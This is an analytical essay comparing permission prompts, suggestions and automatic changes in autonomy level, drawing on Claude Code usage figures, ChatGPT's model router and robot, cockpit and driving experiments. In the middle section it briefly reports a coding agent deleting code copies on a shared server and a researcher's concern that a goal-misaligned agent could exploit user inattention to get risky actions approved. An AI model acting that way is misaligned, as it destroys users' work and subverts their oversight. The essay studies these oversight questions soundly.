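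Whether permission requests are worth keeping depends on how the user answers them. Suppose one command in 10,000 would destroy a 40-hour week's work. Each unchecked command then loses 14.4 seconds on average. A programmer who spends 10 seconds on each request and catches 90 percent of the bad commands saves 13 seconds, for a net gain of 3. One who clicks after 2 seconds and catches only 13.6 percent saves about 2 seconds, so the requests are worth nothing to them. If the worst command destroyed only half a week's work, both would do better without the requests. (All these figures are invented except the 13.6 percent.)

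People who already approve requests by habit therefore lose little by turning them off, and Kirlik would expect this sort of choice. Keeping the agent's level of autonomy low protects these users very little, so they need either a better way of checking or fewer requests, each deserving more attention.

### Never, once or task by task

Users can leave the setting at its default, change it once, or adjust it to suit each task. The figures in Anthropic's August announcement give some idea of how common each is.

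Sixty-two percent of users had at some point turned off all permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. Some of the other 38 percent may have written a standing permission by hand, so the share who had never changed the setting is probably below 38 percent.

Lasting changes were common. In June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Five percent had a rule that allowed any shell command, and another 43 percent had one that allowed any program in a language such as Python, which in practice permits nearly as much. Anthropic doesn't make clear whether these are shares of all active users or only of those with rules, but either way, at least about half of the people who wrote a rule had given the agent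 very wide permission.

A standing permission stays in force until the user removes it, so one decision can affect months of work. A researcher who only counts switches between autonomy levels per hour could not tell a user who set a standing permission in March and never revisited it from one who never knew they could set one.

It is much harder to tell whether people adjust the level task by task. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. That could mean a quarter of equally active users always work this way, in which case nobody adjusts the level after the initial choice. It could also mean everyone switches the checks off for one session in four, in which case nearly everyone adjusts it. The same two explanations are possible for the 40 percent of experienced users' sessions that ran on automatic approval.

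The Claude Code figures contradict the claim that operators seldom change the level of autonomy at all, and suggest that many users make a lasting change. They don't show how many users adjust the level from one task to the next. Anthropic could show this by publishing how often the same person switches modes, and whether they switch back for riskier work.

On 14 August 2026, auto mode became the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans, except where users or administrators had already set a different mode. Someone who never changes the setting now gives the agent a good deal of autonomy, whereas before they gave it very little. Comparing usage figures from before and after that date therefore doesn't show what people chose. The number of users who switch back to manual approval would be more informative, but neither the announcement nor its October update includes it.

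### Choosing a reasoning model by hand

Many ChatGPT users kept the faster default model instead of picking a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. That choice affects how much reasoning the model does but not what it may do alone, so it is only indirect evidence about levels of autonomy.

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it added a router, a program that chose between fast and slow models for each question. On 10 August, the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the share of users who used a reasoning model each day had risen from under 1 percent to 7 percent among free users, and from 7 to 24 percent among subscribers to the paid Plus plan. The software developer Willison (2025), who quoted the figures, remarked on how few people had used the old menu to move up from the default model.

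The earlier figures are low, but they count use on a single day, and the daily share would also have been about 7 percent if every Plus subscriber had chosen a reasoning model one day in 14. The increase doesn't isolate the router's effect, either, because many people were presumably trying things out a few days after the launch and the router had been broken for part of the first day. Altman reported the fault in a post quoted by Willison (2025), where he also promised to make it easier to start the slower reasoning by hand.

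On 13 August OpenAI gave users a choice of "Auto", "Fast" and "Thinking". Altman expected most people to want "Auto", according to BGR's *ChatGPT Plus Users Get Access To More Legacy Models* (2025). But in December, according to a release note quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*, the company removed automatic switching for users on its free plan and its cheapest paid plan, Go, and gave them the fast model unless they chose otherwise.

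The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* gives several possible reasons for the rollback, partly from reporting by WIRED. OpenAI said these users preferred the ordinary chat experience. An unnamed source said the router had reduced the number of people using ChatGPT each day, because reasoning could take minutes. The slower models also cost more to run.

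Subscribers to Plus and the more expensive Pro plan kept the router. For a later model, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT* explains that users could turn automatic switching on or off under "Configure" in the model menu. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* announced a "Think" button for free users and a slider for Plus and Pro subscribers, to set how much thought goes into each answer.

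People who ignored the old menu may not have known what the models did, as The Decoder suggests, or they may have preferred a quick answer. Some free users seem to have left when the router chose the model for them, which gives some support to the idea that they preferred quick answers. A button beside the question is a better test of whether people lacked knowledge of the models, because it is easy to find and clearly named, but OpenAI's announcement gives no figures for its use.

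### Asking at uncertain moments

An agent can also stop and ask when it is unsure, whatever level the user has set. In its February study, Anthropic found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

Anthropic trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous, and recommends that other companies do the same. The argument for asking resembles Rouse's. A user can't foresee every difficulty when choosing a setting, and may not be watching when one arises. With the payment bug, the agent might find that it could either reject the second charge or refund it afterwards, and it couldn't work out from any permission rule which the shop prefers.

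But an agent can ask only about doubts it has, so a confident mistake triggers no question. In one such incident at Anthropic, an agent that was trying to help misread an instruction and deleted copies of code on a shared server. The February study couldn't show that Claude stopped at the right moments, and Anthropic warns that some of Claude's questions may have been unnecessary. Unnecessary questions, like the false prompts in the drone example, take up users' time and may teach them to answer without thinking.

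Feng and colleagues leave open how an agent should recognise which actions are serious enough to need approval. They also worry that an agent whose goals conflict with its user's might take advantage of the user's inattention to get risky actions approved. A limit that the user sets in advance is safer in that case, as long as something other than the agent enforces it. In auto mode, for example, the checker is designed never to approve sending private code or passwords to an outside service. A user who wants to send them has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

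Limits set in advance protect only against dangers someone has thought of. Very broad permissions are popular, which suggests that many users won't write careful limits.

Questions and settings usually serve different purposes, though. Offering a choice between approaches accounted for 35 percent of Claude Code's reasons for stopping, clarifying a vague request for 13 percent, and getting approval before acting for 11 percent. The agent mostly needed information, which no autonomy setting would have provided. The programmer with the payment bug should therefore expect a question about refunds, but shouldn't rely on the agent to stop and ask before uploading untested code to the live shop. That upload should require approval however confident the agent is.

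## What happens when the system prompts or makes the change

When the drones' operator doesn't change the level of autonomy in a storm, the control station could show that a drone is in trouble, suggest moving it to (c), carry out a change planned before take-off, or decide by itself to make the change. Each successive option relies less on the operator's memory and gives the operator less control over the decision.

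Researchers have tried all four remedies, mostly with robots, cars and simulated cockpits. Hardly any of the studies began with operators who were neglecting a control, so the results are better evidence of the remedies' side effects than of how well they correct non-use.

### Showing that a robot is in trouble

The mildest remedy is a cue that leaves the decision to the operator. In *Robot Health Indicator*, Ramesh, Englund and colleagues (2023) tested such a cue with eight people, who operated a simulated robot on two search-and-rescue courses. Obstacles, rough ground and laser scanner noise made the robot's work harder. Participants could let the robot drive itself to each waypoint or take over with a joystick. Throughout the run, they also judged whether pairs of solid objects were the same.

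On one course, the screen had a "health bar" like those in video games. It showed how well the robot was coping on a scale from 0 to 1, fading from green to amber around 0.7 and from amber to red around 0.5. The researchers explained that a robot in poor health was more likely to fail and the bar could help participants decide when to change the level of autonomy.

With the bar, participants had manual control for 65 percent of the time that the robot's health was below 0.7, compared with 45 percent without it. Given the share of each run that the robot spent in poor health, this means it was driving itself in that state for roughly 22 percent of the run with the bar and 43 percent without it.

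Participants also judged objects less accurately with the bar, getting 90 percent right compared with 95 percent without it. Ramesh and colleagues had expected the bar to save effort, but suggest that it gave people one more thing to watch. Reported workload and finishing times hardly differed, and most participants preferred having the bar. One said that without it, "I had to actively use my brain" to notice when the robot needed help.

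These results are fragile. The study had only eight participants, and the bar always appeared on the same course, so a difference between the courses could explain some of the effect. The researchers also say that the robot spent less time in poor health because people took over, but that reduction could easily be due to chance (p = 0.17).

One participant didn't know what to do when the bar turned amber. A drone operator would often have this problem, because a red symbol over drone 4 shows that something is wrong but not whether (b) or (c) would help. A cue like this is most useful when there is only one sensible response, such as taking hold of the joystick.

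### Suggesting the change

A suggestion removes that doubt by naming the level. Baker and Yanco designed such suggestions for a robot in 2004, but according to *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots*, they presented no data on how operators used the control for changing levels. Two later experiments provide better evidence because each compared suggestions with automatic changes, using the same method to time both.

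In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2026), 24 US Army aviators did four cockpit-like tasks at once. They turned off warning lights, retuned a radio when they heard their callsign, kept a drifting circle on a target, and pumped fuel between tanks. Automation could take over any of the four tasks, but it made mistakes and was set to score only 80 to 85 percent.

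A model estimated the pilot's workload from the tasks in progress. When the estimate passed an upper limit, the software picked the task whose automation should reduce workload the most. In some sessions it suggested the change by turning that task's switch red and left the decision to the pilot, while in others it automated the task without the pilot's approval. When the estimate fell below a lower limit, the software suggested or made a change back toward manual control.

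The screen occasionally froze and the pilots answered questions about what had been happening. Their scores for understanding averaged about 0.84 out of 1 when the system suggested changes and 0.64 when it made them automatically. Vogl and colleagues found that suggestions improved trust in the automation, and that pilots who had received them spent less time checking tasks they had handed over. Overall workload ratings were almost the same across sessions, at 60 to 62 out of 100.

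The gap in understanding is large, but one of the sample questions was which tasks had been automated in the previous round, and someone who pressed the switches has an obvious advantage in answering that. The answer is still useful to know, since pilots who have lost track of what the machine is doing may work on the wrong task.

A bigger difficulty is that the automatic version also took away the pilots' switches, so they couldn't reverse a change or make their own. Some of the harm may have come from that loss of control. The experiment is good evidence against automatic changes that pilots can't undo, but much weaker evidence against automatic changes in general.

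Vogl and colleagues recommend that the system suggest changes in autonomy by default. They also recommend hiding a panel that showed the workload estimate and its limits, because it added to the pilots' workload, and they say pilots anticipated events better without it. But average anticipation scores were higher with the panel (0.72 and 0.54) than without it (0.21 and 0.36), so their advice to hide it has weaker support than their advice to use suggestions.

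### Drivers who received the same advice as the car

The other experiment favoured having the machine make the change. In *Should Steering Settings be Changed by the Driver or by the Vehicle* (Melman, Weijerman and colleagues, 2022), 24 young drivers used a simulator with two steering settings. The fast setting turned the front wheels twice as far for the same movement of the steering wheel, which helped in bends but made it harder to hold a steady line on a straight road. The setting doesn't alter how much the car does by itself, so the result is only indirect evidence about levels of autonomy.

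The simulated car travelled at a constant 100 km/h past slower traffic, along an empty straight and then through bends. In one condition, the car changed the setting automatically at three fixed points. In another, drivers changed it with a button on the back of the steering wheel, and an arrow on the dashboard advised them to do so at the same three points. The researchers added the arrow to give drivers the same information as the car. The study therefore compared a prompt with an automatic change, although the researchers described it as a comparison between driver and car.

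When the car changed the setting, drivers kept to their lane better in the bends and found them less effort to drive. Drivers mostly followed the arrows, but about five were slow to return to the slow setting after heavy traffic, and one drove all the bends in the slow setting. They switched 5.5 times on average, compared with the car's three changes.

Forgetting probably had little to do with this. About ten drivers switched to the fast setting before the arrow for the bends appeared, so they had already seen the need. Drivers who responded slowly after the traffic seem to have waited until they had passed every car. They may have missed the arrow or not wanted their steering to change while overtaking.

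The automatic version also had an unusually good trigger, because the researchers knew exactly where the bends were. Melman and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which automatic changes led to more workload and lower preference ratings than changes made by the operator, because participants found the trigger confusing or inappropriate. A drone that misjudges a storm would be more like the system in that experiment than like a car on a mapped road.

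### Planning the changes in advance

Planning the changes in autonomy before the work starts can avoid both the interruption of a prompt and the surprise of an automatic change. In *An assigned responsibility system for robotic teleoperation control* (Small, Lee and Mann, 2018), the planner divides a job into steps and assigns each one a level of autonomy. Software detects when a step is complete and moves the robot to the level for the next one. People know beforehand when the robot will need them and when they can take a break.

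Twenty people used the system to send a real robot around a mock industrial site and close four valves. For each valve, the operator marked waypoints and the robot drove to them. The operator then manually lined the robot up with the valve, while the screen highlighted the valve in the camera image. Finally, the robot closed the valve by itself.

Small and colleagues compared this plan with three other arrangements. In two of them the operator did everything by hand, once with the software that tracked progress and once without it. In the third, the robot did everything.

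| Arrangement | Average time (seconds) | Failed steps out of 80 | Workload (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand, without tracking | 236 | 0 | 46 |
| By hand, with tracking | 180 | 1 | 40 |
| Planned changes of level | 174 | 12 | 38 |
| Fully automatic | 105 | 15 | 22 |

The planned changes traded reliability for speed, but most of the speed gained over the plainest arrangement came from tracking. The software measured the strain on the robot's wrist and could alert the operator as soon as a valve was shut, which saved repeated attempts to turn it. Adding planned changes of level saved only another six seconds, and failures rose from one to 12. The automation caused these failures, largely because errors built up in the robot's map until it got lost.

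The plan could also annoy operators. The positioning step ended as soon as the software detected the valve, sometimes before the operator was happy with the robot's position. The robot then took over and locked the operator out, even if it was struggling from a poor starting point. Some operators became so frustrated that they hid the valve from the camera until they had finished lining up the robot.

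These operators knew what would happen next, but they didn't control when. Small and colleagues suggest letting the operator report that a step is complete, which would let the operator decide when each planned change happens. The operators hadn't written the plan, and might have been more patient with it if they had. A drone operator who sets the rule before take-off would at least have chosen the condition, but the storm could still trigger the change at a bad moment.

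### Letting the robot take over

The robot in Chiou's maze experiment, which people switched about every 42 seconds, later gained the ability to change its own level. *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots* explains how it decided. A planning program worked out how fast the robot should be moving towards its destination if nothing got in the way. The software compared this with the robot's actual speed and smoothed the result:

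error = planned speed − actual speed

smoothed error = 0.06 × error + 0.94 × previous smoothed error

The smoothing makes the software ignore brief pauses. If the robot stops and the error stays at its maximum of 0.1 metres per second, the smoothed error takes 20 updates to pass the threshold of 0.07. The researchers chose this threshold by comparing the software's decisions with those of the earlier operators.

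In pilot tests this version still switched far too often. The researchers replaced the single threshold with overlapping bands for small, medium and large errors, and stopped the software from switching while the robot was reversing, because whoever was driving was probably backing out of trouble.

Sixteen of the original participants came back seven months later to try the new robot in the same maze. When both they and the robot could change the level of autonomy, they finished in 374 seconds on average and rated their workload at 33 out of 100. In their earlier runs, when only they could change it, they averaged 419 seconds and rated their workload at 44.

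Chiou and colleagues take this as evidence for the new system, though they acknowledge that practice may have helped. Practice is probably the main reason for the faster times, since everyone had used the operator-only version first. The robot made only 1.3 of the 13.6 switches in an average run, and none for four people, so it is hard to see how its switches could have saved 45 seconds.

In other runs, only the robot could switch. It did so about three times per run, and people finished in 392 seconds with a workload rating of 29. Comparing these runs with the earlier ones has the same problem, but the robot managed with far fewer switches than people had made, so many of theirs were probably unnecessary.

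The second experiment was fairer, because every participant tried each version and the order varied. Twelve people drove a real robot through a corridor and offices, looking for hazard signs and disaster victims. A toy meerkat represented a living victim and a teddy bear a dead one. After searching each area, the operator marked their finds on a paper floor plan.

| Average result | Joystick only | Operator could switch | Operator or robot could switch |
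|---|---|---|---|
| Time to finish (seconds) | 366 | 328 | 350 |
| Workload (out of 100) | 39 | 26 | 30 |
| Switches per run | None | 9.1 | 15.1, of which the robot made 3.4 |

Operators were significantly faster when only they could change the level than when they used the joystick. When the robot could change it too, the advantage over the joystick was smaller and no longer significant. The difference between the two switching versions could also be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't show that letting the robot switch slowed operators down. Even so, the benefit in the maze can't be taken for granted.

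The problem may have been that the operators reversed about three out of four of the robot's changes. That would explain why they made 11.7 switches themselves when the robot could also switch, 2.6 more than when they were in sole charge. Some had driven up to a hazard sign to read it while the software still had the centre of the room as their goal. The software detected no progress towards the centre and took over, and the operators took control back.

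Some participants said they generally trusted the robot's changes but found them intrusive at times. Others thought they were redundant because it was already easy to switch manually. A system that acts for the operator is most useful when the operator can't act, but these operators could switch by pressing a button.

### Taking over from a distracted driver

A driver who is looking away from the road is a better candidate for that kind of help. In *Adaptive automation*, Cabrall, Janssen and de Winter (2018) asked 31 people to steer a simulated car at a fixed 70 km/h and change a CD six times during the drive. An eye tracker recorded when they looked away from the screen.

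In the "backup" condition, the car took over the steering after the driver had looked away for 1.5 seconds. It gave the steering back once they had looked at the road for a total of 4.5 seconds without another long glance away. In the "forced" condition, the car normally steered but handed control to the driver when they looked away. Cabrall and colleagues note that car makers commonly do this to discourage drivers from relying on the automation too much.

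| Median result | Driver always steered | Backup | Forced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest distance from the lane's centre (metres) | 2.49 | 1.67 | 3.14 |
| Workload (out of 100) | 47 | 32 | 47 |
| Score for changing the CD (out of 10) | 8.5 | 9.0 | 8.7 |
| Drivers who preferred it | 8 | 22 | 1 |

The lane was five metres wide, so the typical driver who always steered let the middle of the car drift almost to the edge of the lane at the worst moment. With backup, the typical driver stayed well inside it. Both automatic versions responded to the same sign of distraction, so the direction of the change matters a lot. For the drones, a system that detects an inattentive operator and moves everything from (c) to (b) would send more requests to someone who isn't answering.

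Drivers looked away more when they had backup. This was reasonable because the automated steering never failed, but the same habit would be dangerous with a less reliable system. The handback was also flawed because the steering wheel was disconnected while the car steered itself. If the driver was holding the wheel off centre when control returned, the car's steering jumped.

Neither condition let drivers turn on the automation themselves, though three of the 13 people who left comments said they would prefer to. The experiment therefore shows that automatic backup is better than no help, but drivers might have done just as well with a button to press before reaching for the CD.

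### The results side by side

Only three of the studies compare a change made by the system with one made by the operator. The table shows what each remedy was compared with.

| Study | Who made the change | Performance | Workload | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ramesh and colleagues, health bar | Operator with a cue, against operator without one | More manual control of failing robots, less accurate on the other task | No clear difference | Most preferred the bar |
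| Vogl and colleagues, cockpit tasks | Pilot after a suggestion, against system | Better understanding with suggestions | Overall ratings almost the same | More trust with suggestions |
| Melman and colleagues, steering settings | Driver after advice, against car | Better lane-keeping in bends when the car switched | Less effort in bends when the car switched | 13 chose the driver, 11 the car |
| Small and colleagues, valves | Plan, against manual control with tracking | Similar speed, many more failures | No clear difference | Over half liked manual control with tracking best |
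| Chiou and colleagues, maze | Operator or robot, against operator alone | Faster, but after earlier practice | Lower, but after earlier practice | Most trusted the robot to take over |
| Chiou and colleagues, offices | Operator or robot, against operator alone | No clear difference | No clear difference | Some found the robot intrusive or redundant |
| Cabrall and colleagues, distracted drivers | Car, against a driver with no automation | Smaller drift from the lane's centre | Lower | 22 of 31 preferred backup |

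The experiments by the Air Force laboratory, Bailey and Montgomery also had mixed results. Automatic changes saved time or effort in the first two, but people noticed more or made proportionally fewer mode errors when they made the changes themselves.

Automatic changes seem to save operators some effort and sometimes improve performance on the immediate task, while changes operators make themselves help them keep track of what the system is doing. This is roughly the trade-off between workload and predictability that Miller and Parasuraman described, although the evidence comes from small studies of very different tasks.

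Melman and colleagues quote a review that found substantial evidence for adaptive automation but not for adaptable automation. That evidence was of benefits over manual control and conventional automation, so it doesn't show that an automatic change would work better than a well-timed suggestion.

### Where performance and preference part

Melman's drivers disagreed about the version that changed settings automatically, which gave the best results in the bends. Twelve of the 24 ranked it first among the four steering systems, but ten ranked it third or fourth. Only four ranked the version with the button third or fourth. Drivers who disliked the fast setting could leave the button alone, so that version suited more tastes.

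In the valve experiment, people liked the fully automatic robot least, although it was the fastest and required the least work. Several were frustrated that they couldn't step in when it struggled. Manual control with tracking was slower but far more reliable, so people's preferences can reflect differences in performance that speed doesn't measure.

Operators can also prefer a design that is less safe. The drivers in Cabrall's study may have liked backup partly because it let them ignore the road, which is pleasant but makes it dangerous when the automation fails.

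People seem to resent an automatic change to a task they are in the middle of doing and to welcome one to a task they have left. Among those who complained, the operators who hid the valve were still lining up the robot, those who fought the robot in the offices were trying to read a sign, and Melman's drivers were still overtaking when the automatic version changed their steering. Cabrall's drivers, by contrast, had their eyes and one hand on a CD player when the car took over.

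If that is right, a control station should take into account what the operator is doing as well as how busy they are. An operator dealing with drone 2 would probably welcome having drone 7 moved to (c), but not having drone 2 moved while they are steering it over a roof, even if their workload were the same.

The preferences of trained staff matter even if, unlike car buyers, they can't refuse to use a feature, because dislike also affects performance. People who hide valves or keep reversing the robot's changes are putting effort into defeating the system, and the designer can't assume that training will stop them.

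### An experiment that would decide

To compare prompting with automatic switching, researchers would need to vary only whether the operator or the system acts on the trigger. The following design would do this for the drones.

Trained operators would learn to move drones between (b) and (c), then spend six weeks away from the control station. This would give them a real chance to forget the selector, which none of the experiments above did. On their return, each would fly three one-hour missions in varied order. In one, nothing would prompt them. In another, the station would suggest a change, which they could accept with one press. In a third, the station would make the change and announce it, and they could undo it with one press.

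Each mission would contain the same number of occasions, fixed in advance, when a change in the level of autonomy would be useful. Half would arise while the operator was busy with another drone, and half while they were steering the drone that would benefit from the change. The trigger would also raise some false alarms, and its accuracy would vary between groups of operators.

The office experiment can be used to estimate how many people this would take. Researchers would need about 33 people, instead of 12, for an 80 percent chance of detecting the 22-second difference measured between the two switching versions. This assumes that the true difference and spread match those measured, and that a person's time in one version does not help predict their time in the other. To detect a difference of similar relative size within each group, researchers would need about 33 people per group.

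Beyond speed and errors, the researchers would have to record how operators answered right and wrong prompts. A simple model shows why:

advantage of automatic switching per trigger = q(1 − a)G − (1 − q)rH + c

Here q is the share of triggers that are correct, a is the share of correct prompts that the operator accepts, and r is the share of false prompts that the operator rejects. G is the gain from a useful change, H is the harm from an unwanted one, and c is what the operator loses by dealing with a prompt. The first term is the value of useful changes that a prompted operator would turn down or miss. The second is the harm the operator would prevent by rejecting false prompts.

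In an invented example, G = 25, H = 20 and c = 4, and the operator accepts 80 percent of correct prompts and rejects 70 percent of false ones. Automatic switching is then better than prompting if the trigger is right more than 53 percent of the time. This threshold rises to 74 percent if the operator responds correctly to 95 percent of both kinds of prompt. With the original operator but a harm of 60, the threshold is 81 percent.

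The value of prompting therefore depends on how well the operator can spot a bad suggestion. If operators accept prompts as readily as Anthropic's testers approved dangerous commands, r is close to zero and a prompt does little except delay the change. If they reject most false prompts, they add information that the trigger lacks, such as the position of a rescue helicopter.

Prompting would be the better choice if prompted operators changed the level of autonomy on nearly all the occasions when it was useful, rejected most false alarms, and understood the state of the drones better afterwards. Automatic switching would be better if operators still missed many useful prompts, and noticed and undid unwanted automatic changes before those did much harm. The better choice could well differ between the two halves of the mission, with automatic switching better for drones that the operator has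 left alone and prompts better for the one they are steering. If operators did just as well in the mission without prompts, even after six weeks away, there would be no forgetting for prompts or automatic switching to correct.
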